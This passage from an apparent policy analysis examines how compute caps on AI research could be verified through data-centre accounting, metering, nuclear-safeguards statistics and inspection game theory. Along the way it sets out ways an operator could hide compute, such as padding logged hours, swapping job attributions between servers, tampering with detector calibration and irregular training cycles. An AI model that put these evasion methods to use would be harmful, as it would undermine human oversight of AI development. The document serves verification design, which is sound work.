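For a regime that aims to slow research, it is better to set the tolerated discrepancy as a share of the fleet than as a number of chips. The gain from cheating depends on h/c, so 1,000 hidden chips matter less in a larger fleet. Whitfill and Wu's second version strengthens this argument. If companies have to test ideas on near-frontier models, and those models grow with the fleet, the same 1,000 chips can run fewer useful tests each year. Better algorithms don't offset this, because they make the experiments and the frontier model more efficient by the same factor. A fixed limit on hidden chips therefore becomes stricter than the regime needs as the fleet grows.

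The tolerance should be a share of permitted research compute rather than of all compute. If it were set at a tenth of the cap, for example, the compute that could go undetected would speed up research by about the same amount after governments lowered the cap.

A fixed limit on hidden compute works better than a percentage for guarding against a particular capability, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, because a percentage quickly becomes too loose. If the fleet grows 2.2 times a year and the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the same hidden percentage can do 6.6 times as much after one year and 44 times as much after two. A small company could also stay well within its percentage and still be dangerous once the capability requires little enough compute.

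Setting the tolerance as a percentage also causes problems between states with different amounts of compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If each could hide 3% of its compute, the hidden American compute would equal about 27% of China's total. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for an absolute limit, but American negotiators could reply that the same number of hidden chips would speed up China's smaller research programme far more than America's.

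The share of compute that is hidden also doesn't show how fast a country could break out of an agreement. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause software progress while the stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought calculates that total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033, so if the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster. Even careful accounting would not prevent this, because every chip could be declared and compliant until the deal ended.

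A regime could set both limits and apply whichever is stricter. The share limit would protect the slowdown, and the fixed limit, revised several times a year, would guard against specific capabilities. At a large company, the fixed limit would soon be stricter, and the verifier would again need thousands of spot checks because the significant quantity would be small.

### Evidence that would settle it

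Companies could measure g directly by randomly assigning different compute budgets to similar research teams and recording how long each takes to reach the same improvement. A team with half the compute should take 1.4 times as long if g is 0.5 and 1.7 times as long if g is 0.78. The experiment would need many teams because research progress is erratic. It would probably also understate the effect on a whole company, because teams with less compute can borrow ideas from teams with more.

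Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. If several companies regularly published such snapshots, along with capability scores and the number of AI agents doing research, economists could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio with measured ones. The most useful data would cover periods when a company's research compute changed suddenly for an outside reason, such as a delayed data centre.

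To choose between a limit set as a share and one set as a fixed amount, researchers need to know how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's size is nearly as informative as a full one, a small hidden site could contribute a great deal to AI research. Companies could check this in their own records by counting how many of the ideas that worked at small scale also worked in the final model. To help revise a fixed limit each year, an auditor could train a reference model to the same score every year with the best current methods and publish how many GPU-hours it took.

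## How precisely a data centre's compute use can be measured

In the model just described, a 15% cap might gain a year, and a company that hides 1.1 to 1.4% of its compute undoes about a month of that gain. An account can reveal a breach of that size only if its sigma, the standard deviation of the error in the balance, is small enough. Every sigma for compute so far has been an assumption, and nobody appears to have published a measured one for a large data centre. Better evidence exists on some of the individual errors, and it gives a fair idea of which would contribute most to sigma.

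### Chips and hours

*Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from Ai2, a US research institute that runs thousands of AI chips, distinguishes several things an operator can measure. Availability is how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work. Occupancy is the share of available time that the operator assigns to jobs. Utilisation is how much of a chip's capacity a job uses. An account in GPU-hours covers availability and occupancy fairly well, but it can balance perfectly whether utilisation is very low or very high.

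The number of chips in a declared data centre is the easiest figure to check. Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers and count again if anyone disputes the result. If they miss 100 chips out of 100,000, the error is only 0.1% of capacity. Counting chips from outside is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using permits, company documents and satellite images, had identified the facilities housing 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Chip makers could help locate chips, though a chip's location doesn't show what it computed. Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States must prove the location of the Nvidia chips they rent out, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

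Nobody can recount hours of use afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the unit that supplies power to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to show whether anyone has bypassed them. An inspector who discovers in June that a meter was faulty in March can correct the March balance only if the raw readings survive. The operator should therefore keep those readings, along with the inputs and outputs of its workloads. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from AI inference costs about 0.01% as much as processing it.

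Broken and spare chips make up much of the idle time, which was 7% in the example disclosures by Larsen and Dean. Failures are frequent in large clusters. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, yet the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A dead chip draws little power, so a meter on each server should confirm most of this downtime.

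Chips that are occupied but idle are harder to account for. Researchers at Ai2 held chips for later use by running empty jobs on them, which saved waiting in a queue. These hours would count as research in a compute account, so an honest company would slightly overstate how much research it did, while a dishonest one could use the hours for something else.

### Chips that do two jobs at once

Suppose a company records 60,000 chips as serving customers, but customers keep them busy only part of the time. If research takes up another 10% of the chips' time, the company gets the equivalent of 6,000 chips doing research full time. Its accounts would still show the correct number of chips and hours, with no unexplained compute.

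*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a sensor could expose hidden training. A probe around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran inference or trained a small model. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of the declared work alone, so that it would flag anything different. In some runs, training and inference ran side by side on the chip, with training taking about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The detector flagged every five-second window of hidden training at all three levels.

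The result is encouraging, but in the 50% run, where the chip's own software decided how to divide the time, some stretches scored only just above the alarm threshold. Kimpson didn't test training shares below 25%, which a careful cheat would choose, and a large company serves dozens of models under changing loads. The detector also shows only whether a chip did something undeclared. Nobody has tested the further calculation needed to turn its alarms into GPU-hours for the balance.

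### From operations to GPU-hours

An operator can usually give stronger evidence of what it computed than of how long the work had to take. It can hand over a trained model and its data, or a sample of replies to customers, and a verifier can work out how many arithmetic operations the work required. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare that number with physical measurements of the chips.

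| Method | What the verifier measures | What the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assume efficient work | Chip-hours | The hours an efficient operator would need |
| B. Estimate operations from power | Operations performed by the chips | Declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated ones |
| C. Match physical signatures | Chip-hours | Hours in which power or data traffic looks as the declared work should |

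Method A uses the formula

**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)**

A declared training run of 10^25 operations on H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours at 50% utilisation and 3.5 million at 40%. The 700,000 GPU-hour difference is more than twice what a training run of 10^24 operations, which the MIRI draft bans, would need. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. A verifier can narrow this range a lot by looking at similar jobs on similar clusters, since training commonly reaches about 50%, but Baker and colleagues expect that significant error may remain.

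Method B starts from the electricity meter. The verifier multiplies the energy a chip used by the number of operations it performs per joule. The meter probably adds little error, because the ones that utilities use to bill large customers are typically accurate to within 0.5%. The number of operations per joule is less certain. A chip also spends energy on moving data to and from memory and loses some to leakage, and running it at a higher clock speed raises its power draw by more than its output. The verifier therefore has to know what kind of work the chip was doing before converting energy into operations.

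Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this. Suppose the power readings of one server fit either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, and those of a second server fit either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 units of B on the second. It actually did 200 units of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, so it can produce the declared results and still have 100 undeclared units of each job. They propose rejecting any explanation in which swapping the jobs between servers would have produced more work.

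Precision also depends on where the meters are placed. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which introduces errors. Measuring each chip separately avoids those errors but may require redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors.

### Work that chips do twice

Training software can either store intermediate results or recalculate them when they are needed. Recalculating saves memory, so it is common. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

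At the efficiency assumed above, the extra operations amount to 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 4% of a fortnight's capacity in a fleet of 100,000 chips. A verifier using method B would mistake this for undeclared work, even if the operator is honest. But if the verifier allows 50% extra for every training run, an operator with enough memory to avoid recalculating can use the whole allowance for something else.

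Engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Model utilisation counts only the operations that the model strictly needs, while hardware utilisation also counts operations repeated through recalculation. The verifier could cap the ratio of hardware utilisation to model utilisation. Baker and colleagues note that banning recalculation would make training substantially less efficient. The two figures are normally the same in inference, so method B suits inference better than training.

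A second estimate from a different starting point can reveal some of these mistakes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute and suggests checking whether the results agree. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips, hours, peak speed and utilisation. The parameter-based estimate uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

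The comparison is useful only if the utilisation figure has an independent source. Companies normally calculate utilisation by dividing the parameter-based estimate by what the chips could have done at full speed. If a company then uses that figure in the hardware-based estimate, the two estimates will agree however much it has overstated its hours. The verifier needs to measure utilisation separately, for example by re-running part of the job.

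### Old chips and new chips

An operator with several types of chip also has to convert their compute use to a common unit, and the basic data for this aren't always available. According to the University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, the accounting log on one of the university's clusters records that a job used a GPU but not which model.

The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would include the chip type, but someone would still have to choose a ratio for converting between chips. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the older A100 at 16-bit arithmetic but has only about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth. The appropriate ratio depends on the workload, because arithmetic speed matters more for training and bandwidth matters more for generating text.

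Suppose a company uses 80,000 H100s for customers and 40,000 A100s for research. If one H100 counts as 3.2 A100s, research takes 14% of the company's compute, just within a 15% cap. If one H100 counts as 1.6 A100s, research takes 24%. More careful metering can't settle which figure is right, so the parties would have to agree on a ratio in advance.

The balance itself is less sensitive to the conversion ratio between chip types, because the verifier can draw up a separate balance for each type and convert only the unexplained remainder. If 1% of the A100 hours are unexplained, that is equivalent to the use of 400 A100s, or either 125 or 250 H100s depending on the ratio, so the factor-of-two uncertainty applies only to a small quantity.

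### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

When a verifier adds up many compute balances, random errors partly cancel but systematic errors don't, as at a plutonium plant. The figures here show how small a mistake would shift the balance by 1% of capacity. They assume a fleet of 100,000 chips, with 7% of capacity idle and the rest used for declared work.

| Source of error | Mistake that shifts the balance by about 1% | Over many fortnights |
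|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 1,000 chips | Repeats until someone recounts |
| Idle time | One seventh of the reported idle time | Cancels if the cause is random failures |
| Utilisation (method A) | Half a percentage point, for work that runs at 50% | Repeats for as long as the same work runs |
| Recalculation (method B) | 1% more operations than the verifier allowed for | Repeats for as long as the same work runs |
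| Power meter (method B) | A calibration error of 1% | Repeats until someone recalibrates the meter |

Inspectors should easily be able to count the chips precisely enough, and good meters can measure power precisely enough. Measuring utilisation to within half a percentage point is much harder, and an error in that figure repeats every fortnight. If a balance relies on method A, utilisation error is therefore likely to be the largest part of sigma.

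Some variation in speed averages out over time. Meta noticed that throughput during Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, apparently because of temperature. This daily swing hardly affects the total over a fortnight, although a verifier who calibrated in winter might still be slightly wrong in summer. Slow components cause larger but shorter disturbances. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research in which overheating chips and congested networks cut training speed by tens of percent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours.

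Kimpson's H200 experiment measured an error that more data from the same day would not fix. A detector fitted to about four minutes of recordings from one day flagged 11% of the rest of that day's run and 29% of the same declared work on other days. The main detector, which used recordings from several days, flagged only 0.6% of the text-generation work on the test day. Calibrating over many days is cheap, and verifiers should do it before buying more accurate sensors.

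### A fleet of 100,000 chips

This example is illustrative because the value of sigma is assumed. An operator has 100,000 H100s and closes its account every two weeks, so its capacity per period is 100,000 × 336 hours, or 33.6 million GPU-hours. If sigma is 1% of capacity, it equals 336,000 GPU-hours. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the verifier has a 90% chance of detecting undeclared use of 2.93 sigma, the multiple from the nuclear test. That is about 983,000 GPU-hours, or 2,900 chips running for the full two weeks.

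Over a year, the verifier can add up 26 of these balances. A steady hidden project then adds 26 times as much to the total as it does to a single balance. If the errors are independent, sigma grows only by a factor of √26, or 5.1, so the smallest hidden project the verifier can detect falls to about 570 chips. If the errors are systematic, sigma also grows 26-fold, and adding up the balances does not improve detection.

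| Hidden use detected with 90% probability | Sigma of 1% | Sigma of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| One fortnight, in GPU-hours | 983,000 | 2.95 million |
| One fortnight, in chips running throughout | 2,900 | 8,800 |
| One year, independent errors, in chips | 570 | 1,700 |
| One year, systematic errors, in chips | 2,900 | 8,800 |

Real errors would be a mixture of random and systematic. If a sigma of 1% includes a systematic part of 0.3%, the smallest number of chips the verifier can detect after a year rises from 570 to about 1,000. Collecting balances for another ten years would bring it no lower than about 880. Removing a small systematic error can therefore help more than greatly reducing random errors.

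Whether errors are independent or systematic also determines whether the account can protect the slowdown. Hiding 1,100 to 1,400 chips in a fleet of this size would shorten the year's delay by a month. With a sigma of 1%, the annual total would reveal them if the errors were independent. If the errors were systematic, a company could hide about 1.6% of its compute all year with an even chance of escaping detection, shortening the delay by five or six weeks. To detect 1,100 to 1,400 chips despite systematic errors, the verifier would need a sigma of 0.4 to 0.5%.

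Adding up balances only helps detect steady diversion. If the operator diverts 983,000 GPU-hours in a single fortnight, the balance for that fortnight has a 90% chance of revealing it, but the annual total has only a 14% chance, because it also includes the errors of the other 25 periods. A verifier needs to test both the fortnightly balances and the annual total, just as the IAEA looks separately for abrupt and protracted diversion.

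Baker and colleagues might count 2,000 chips working for two months as large-scale use, and this amount falls between these cases. Four fortnightly balances with a sigma of 1% would have a 99% chance of detecting it if the errors were independent and a 64% chance if they were systematic. With a sigma of 3%, the chances would be 38% and 16% respectively.

### Why the same percentage is worse for plutonium

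The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho also had an expected uncertainty of 1%, so its annual balance can detect a loss of the same share of throughput, 2.93%. This is 29 times the 8 kg that inspectors aim to detect, which is only 0.1% of the plant's throughput.

A data centre's target is easier to meet than Rokkasho's, at least for now. The 983,000 GPU-hours in the example are 3.5 times what the MIRI draft's banned training run would take, and 2,900 chips are two to three times the number that would correspond to a month of delay. To meet either target in a single balance, measurements would have to become two to four times more precise, compared with about thirty times at Rokkasho. If sigma were 3%, they would have to become roughly six to eleven times more precise.

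But the comparison makes compute accounting look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the 1% figure for Rokkasho was an expectation based on long experience with scales and chemical samples, whereas the figure for compute is a guess that has not yet been tested in a working data centre. Second, the target of 10^24 operations stays the same while fleets grow. With 300,000 chips and the same percentage error, the smallest detectable use in a fortnight is more than ten times the target.

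### When the operator can choose the error

All these calculations treat measurement error as outside the operator's control, but an operator can create some of it. Ai2 recalls an anecdote about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to teams that kept them busy. Its engineers put infinite loops in their code to raise their usage figures. They were competing with colleagues for machines, not protecting a secret project.

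A company under a research cap has a stronger motive and a simple method. It can log the hours that its customer work would take with less efficient software. Suppose the 100,000-chip operator books 51% of its capacity, or 17.1 million GPU-hours, to customers. If better software lets it produce the same replies in 5% less time and it still logs the original hours, it gains 857,000 GPU-hours for research, equivalent to about 2,550 chips. The replies are genuine, and the customers can confirm them. A verifier who accepts the logged hours sees no discrepancy.

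Under a cap on research computing, a company would gain nothing by padding the hours of a research job, because those hours already count towards the cap. The verifier can therefore concentrate on the hours reported for customer service and other uses outside the cap. Under a ban on particular training runs, however, the company could hide a banned run by padding the hours of any job, including permitted research.

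Baker and colleagues reply that the verifier can model how efficient the work should have been. Under method A, it would credit the operator with only the hours an efficient company would need, and the 857,000 GPU-hours would appear as unexplained compute. If an operator found a better algorithm than the verifier had assumed, the chips' power draw or data traffic might also differ from the model's predictions.

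This works against a cheat, but it also catches an honest operator whose software is 5% slower. With a sigma of 1%, that operator would set off an alarm in about 82% of fortnights. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could help the operator become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. That may be acceptable between an American company and its auditor, but between rival states it means giving away technology. Baker and colleagues do point out that the possible gain in training efficiency is limited, because operators already reach about half of the theoretical maximum.

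A company may also have a good reason to use its chips inefficiently. To make its chatbot answer quickly, it may process fewer requests at a time, which leaves part of each chip's capacity unused. The verifier could ask customers whether they received fast replies, but it would still have to estimate how many extra chips that speed required.

Re-running a random sample of replies on the verifier's own hardware would narrow the estimate. The parties could then agree on a margin for honest inefficiency. The verifier should assume that a cheat will use all of it and add it to the statistical error:

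**smallest use reliably detected = agreed margin + 2.93 sigma**

With a tolerated margin of 2,550 chips and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1%, the verifier can reliably detect about 5,500 hidden chips in one fortnight. If errors are independent from one fortnight to the next, a year of measurements reduces the part due to measurement error to 570 chips and the total to about 3,100. The margin doesn't shrink, because the operator can use all of it every fortnight.

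An operator might also interfere with the calibration. Kimpson set the detector's alarm threshold using 340 windows of declared work, about 28 minutes. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, raised the threshold so far that the detector no longer flagged any of the hidden training in the 50% run. The higher threshold caused no extra false alarms that could have revealed the tampering. A test with ordinary training wouldn't have revealed it either, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of that training.

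Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the calibration and test the detector with examples that closely resemble the declared work. An operator would then have to hide training among customer requests while inspectors are watching the chips, which is considerably harder than doing it on a day it chooses.

Meters on the whole building are harder for the operator to manipulate, but they detect only large projects. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter outside the operator's control detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. Detection relies on the regular rise and fall in power as thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging data. The best way to evade it was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute observations. The meter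 still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day, and in small experiments the irregular training needed 93 to 267% more compute than regular training to learn as much.

The main run in these simulations normally took 90% of the computing load, and the smallest share that Kimpson and colleagues tried was 20%. A project using 2,900 of 100,000 chips would take about 3%. The simulated data centre also ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, each taking a little over 1% of the load, and the detector was set to ignore them. To find a 3% project, the verifier would need meters on individual racks or servers. Even then, the method would miss research that consists of running AI agents, because inference doesn't have the regular cycle of a training run.

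## How soon to detect a discrepancy and how many false alarms to accept

A verifier that knows its sigma still has to decide how often to close the account and how large a remainder should raise an alarm. It has to make these choices together, because more frequent checks find a diversion sooner but also give more chances to accuse an honest operator.

### How quickly hidden compute pays off

The IAEA bases its deadlines on conversion times, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components. Nobody appears to have published a measured equivalent for compute. The nearest thing is Baker and colleagues' scope of thousands of chips for multiple months. They deliberately left it vague because a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time.

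For a single training run, the conversion time is roughly the size of the run divided by the combined speed of the hidden chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 500 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 23 days, 2,000 in six days and 10,000 in 28 hours. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that much lower significant quantities could change the conversion times for nuclear material too. For compute, the conversion time depends directly on the amount, so a regime should set the amount and the detection deadline together.

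These are minimum times, since the operator still has to test the model and put it to use. But six days is less than half of a two-week accounting period.

A breach of a research cap has no such completion point. Under a 15% cap, hiding another 3% of all compute speeds up research by about 15% if the exponent g is 0.78, so the company gains about two days for every fortnight the breach goes undetected. Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* similarly assumes that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time between violation and detection. By contrast, the loss from a banned model is small until the training run is nearly finished, then jumps.

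Late detection is also less useful for compute than for plutonium. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can, at least in principle, take it back. A one-terabyte model fits on a single hard drive, and deleting the known copies doesn't prove that there are no others. The operator still needs chips to run the model, so a verifier could keep it off declared data centres. A better training method discovered in hidden experiments is harder to contain, because the researchers will remember it and can use it in their permitted work, even if they declare every GPU-hour of that work.

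Current proposals use very different intervals: up to 90 days for the MIRI draft's chip register, about two weeks for Larsen and Dean's disclosures, and practically continuous checks in Cankaya's design and at the MIRI draft's declared sites. Baker and colleagues say declarations could be made every few months or every few days, and estimate that detecting a violation several times faster raises the cost by roughly the same multiple. They add that detecting it a few hours sooner may not matter if the governments then need days to discuss the result.

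Two weeks is therefore a reasonable detection time for a research cap but too long for a banned training run on 2,000 chips. The 90-day register wouldn't help with such a run, because it lists the chips but not how they are being used.

### Counting the alarms

A false-alarm probability of 5% sounds modest, but it applies to each check. An honest site that closes its account every two weeks has 26 checks a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

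**1 − 0.95^26 = 74%**

Fifty honest sites would produce an average of 65 false alarms a year (50 × 26 × 0.05). If the errors were entirely systematic, the average would still be 65, but the alarms would come from the same two or three sites every fortnight.

To hold the chance of a false alarm to 5% per site per year, the verifier has to cut it to about 0.2% per check. That raises the alarm threshold from 1.645 to 2.88 sigma, and the diversion that a single check has a 90% chance of detecting rises from 2.93 to about 4.2 sigma.

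| False-alarm limit | Alarm threshold | Use detected 90% of the time | False alarms a year at 50 honest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per check | 1.645σ | 2.93σ | 65 |
| 5% per site per year | 2.88σ | 4.2σ | 2.6 |
| 5% per year for all 50 sites together | 3.95σ | 5.2σ | 0.05 |

For the operator with 100,000 chips and a sigma of 1%, the stricter yearly limit on false alarms means that at least 4,200 chips must be hidden, rather than 2,900, to be reliably detected within a single fortnight.

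These thresholds assume that the verifier knows sigma, but a new regime would have to estimate it from a short record. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues give an example in which inspectors estimate sigma by comparing their measurements with an operator's. The inspectors have ten paired measurements from each of three earlier inspections, with random and systematic errors of equal size. If they use the textbook multiplier of 1.65, there is only a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is 5% or lower. To be 99% sure that it is, they need a multiplier of 2.94. A compute regime that has run for a few months would have a similar problem, so it should start with looser thresholds or treat its first alarms as calibration.

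Closing the account more often doesn't simply make detection faster. If errors are independent, a short period gives them less chance to average out, so only a larger diversion stands out. The following figures are for the same 100,000 chips, with the false-alarm probability held to 5% per year:

| Account closes every | Hidden chips detected 90% of the time | Work they do in that period |
|---|---|---|
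| Day | 18,400 | 440,000 GPU-hours |
| Week | 6,200 | 1.0 million |
| Fortnight | 4,200 | 1.4 million |
| Quarter | 1,400 | 3.0 million |
| Year | 570 | 5.0 million |

A yearly account detects the smallest project, but by then that project has done more than ten times as much work as the one a daily account detects. *Data Analysis for Nuclear Material Accounting* (Shipley, 1979) found the same pattern in a conceptual design for a plant handling 116 kg of plutonium a day. The system would have a 50% chance of detecting a loss of 0.4 kg from one batch within about an hour and a half. Someone who spread the theft over a month could take 3.9 kg before the chance of detection reached 50%.

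At a site this size, even the daily account can't reliably detect the 281,000 GPU-hours of a banned training run, so the verifier has to rely on spot checks or recomputation.

### Slow diversion and the cumulative sum

The verifier of a research cap, like plutonium accountants, has to detect diversion that happens a little at a time. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* points out that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely. Burr and colleagues confirm that a single yearly test detects slow losses better than frequent tests do.

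An operator who knows when the year ends can weaken the yearly test by splitting hidden work across two years. If 570 hidden chips run from July to June, each calendar year contains only half of the work, and the chance of an alarm in each year falls from 90% to 43%. The chance of at least one alarm over both years is 67%.

A cumulative-sum test has no fixed starting date. It goes back to the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, and nuclear accountants use it with near-real-time accountancy. After each period, the verifier updates a running score:

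**new S = max(0, old S + x − k)**

Here x is the period's unexplained compute, measured in sigmas, and k is an allowance for ordinary error. The score S can't fall below zero, so a long honest record can't offset a later discrepancy. The verifier raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. Burr and colleagues give the best k as half the loss the verifier most wants to detect, which is 0.5 for a steady loss of one sigma.

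Suppose the remainders for seven fortnights are 0.9, 1.7, −0.2, 1.4, 0.6, 2.1 and 1.3 sigma. With k at 0.5, the running score is 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 1.8, 1.9, 3.5 and then 4.3. If h is 4, the score exceeds h and triggers the alarm in the seventh fortnight, although no single remainder was above 2.1 sigma.

The statistical software company SAS publishes a table of how long such tests take on average. With k at 0.5 and h at 4, an honest operator waits 335 periods for a false alarm, or about 13 years of fortnights. A test of single periods has the same false-alarm rate if its threshold is 2.75 sigma, so the two can be compared directly:

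| Steady hidden use | Chips, if sigma is 1,000 | Fortnights to detection, cumulative test | Fortnights to detection, single-period test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 500 | 27 | 82 |
| 1σ | 1,000 | 8.4 | 25 |
| 2σ | 2,000 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 3σ | 3,000 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 4σ | 4,000 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The cumulative test takes about 17 weeks to detect a loss of one sigma, and the single-period test takes almost a year. Above roughly three sigma, the single-period test is slightly faster. A verifier can get most of both advantages by running two cumulative tests side by side, as Burr and colleagues suggest, one with a large k and a small h to catch sudden losses and one with a small k and a large h to catch slow ones. Both thresholds must then be slightly higher to keep the combined false-alarm rate down.

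One false alarm in 335 fortnights slightly exceeds the limit of 5% per year used above. Meeting that limit requires an h of about 4.4, interpolated from the SAS table. Detecting a one-sigma loss then takes about 9 fortnights, compared with 33 for the single-period test.

The test has a serious drawback for compute because it cannot distinguish a small repeated error from a small repeated theft. If an honest operator's remainder is consistently too high by a quarter of a sigma, the average wait for a false alarm falls from 335 fortnights to 77, according to the SAS table. At half a sigma, it falls to 27 fortnights, or about one false alarm a year. In the 100,000-chip fleet, half a sigma is 500 chips, an error a verifier could easily make by overestimating the efficiency of the customer-service software.

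Nuclear accountants partly correct for this by subtracting from each balance the value they would predict from earlier balances. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (Burr and Hamada, 2013) includes this adjustment when comparing yearly tests with tests run as the data arrive. The adjustment works well for a diversion that starts late, but if an operator has been diverting the same amount since the first account, it may treat the diversion as normal error. This is another reason to calibrate with workloads of known size.

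### When cheating does not pay

The case for random recomputation relies partly on the idea that a fairly low chance of detection can deter a cheat. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace a branch of game theory on this subject to arms control studies in the 1960s. This branch extends ordinary statistical testing to cases where the inspected party decides whether there is anything to find.

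In the simplest version, from Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, an honest operator gains and loses nothing. A cheat gains d if nobody notices and loses b if the inspector does. With a detection probability p, cheating brings an average of d(1 − p) − bp. This is negative when

**p > d / (b + d)**

Suppose a company would gain $2 billion from hidden research and lose $6 billion in fines and lost business if caught. It would lose money on average by cheating if the chance of detection is above 2/8, or 25%. The single-period test, limited to one false alarm in twenty years, would have about a 55% chance of catching 1,000 hidden chips within a year if errors are independent. That is far below the nuclear standard but more than twice the 25% needed to deter this company.

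The result depends heavily on the penalty. Avenhaus's formula assumes that a penalty follows detection, but a regulator may hesitate, or a court may find the evidence too weak. If only a fraction r of detections lead to a penalty, and the company otherwise keeps its gain, the required detection probability becomes d / (r(b + d)).

| Gain if undetected | Loss if punished | Chance that punishment follows detection | Detection probability needed |
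|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $6 billion | 100% | 25% |
| $2 billion | $6 billion | 50% | 50% |
| $2 billion | $6 billion | 25% | 100% |
| $54 billion | $6 billion | 100% | 90% |
| $54 billion | $6 billion | 50% | No probability is enough |

Doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the chance of detection, and is probably much cheaper than measuring twice as well. The last rows are closer to the case of a state that expects hidden research to give it a decisive lead. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need the nuclear system's 90% detection probability. If the gain is large enough and the penalty doubtful, no amount of inspection deters the state. Verification can then only give other governments early warning, so the time to detection matters more than the probability of punishment.

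False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make honesty less attractive. If each false alarm costs an honest operator f and occurs with probability α, Avenhaus's condition becomes

**p > (d + fα) / (b + d)**

For the company in the first row, with the 74% yearly chance of a false alarm, the required detection probability rises from 25% to 25.1% if a false alarm means answering questions at a cost of $10 million. It rises to 71% if a false alarm means a public accusation that costs the company $5 billion. A regime can therefore accept many more false alarms when each one costs the company little.

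Avenhaus also found that false alarms create a commitment problem. If an inspector is confident that the operator is honest, checking can only produce false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop. The operator can foresee this, and so has a reason to cheat. Honest behaviour becomes a stable outcome again when the inspector credibly announces a fixed testing rule in advance. This is a good argument for writing the alarm threshold into the agreement, even though a cheat could use it to work out how large a discrepancy is likely to pass.

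The timing of inspections should stay secret, however. In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation, one visit during the year may find it earlier, and the operator's gain from cheating grows until detection. Suppose the visit is perfectly accurate. If the operator can see when it has happened, they can start cheating straight afterwards, so deterrence requires a penalty of at least half of what a full year's cheating would bring. If the operator can't observe the visit, about 37% is enough. For the same reason, random recomputation at unannounced times should work better than a check on the last day of every fortnight.

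All these results depend on d and b, neither of which is easy to estimate for AI research. The model also doesn't allow for the possibility that a company might overrate its chances of escaping detection. The formula is more useful for comparing policies than for choosing between a target of, say, 40% and one of 50%.

### What an alarm should set off

An alarm on a balance doesn't show what caused the discrepancy. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification. They cite arms control studies that favour a permanent commission of experts, which can deal with misunderstandings before they become political disputes.

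If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, the verifier can sample more chips, re-run more computations or interview more staff at the suspicious site than would be practical at every site. Similarly, the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's physical inventory, which it calls time-consuming and costly. The operator bears part of the cost, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

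The following ladder is an illustration that uses the thresholds already calculated:

| Step | What triggers it | How often at 50 honest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One fortnight's remainder above 1.645σ | 65 a year |
| Recount of chips, meters and logs | A remainder above 2.88σ, or an alarm from the cumulative test | About 6 a year at most |
| Inspection | The recount leaves the discrepancy in place | About once in three years |
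| Finding of breach | Inspectors find undeclared work, or the operator refuses access | Never, if the inspectors make no mistakes |

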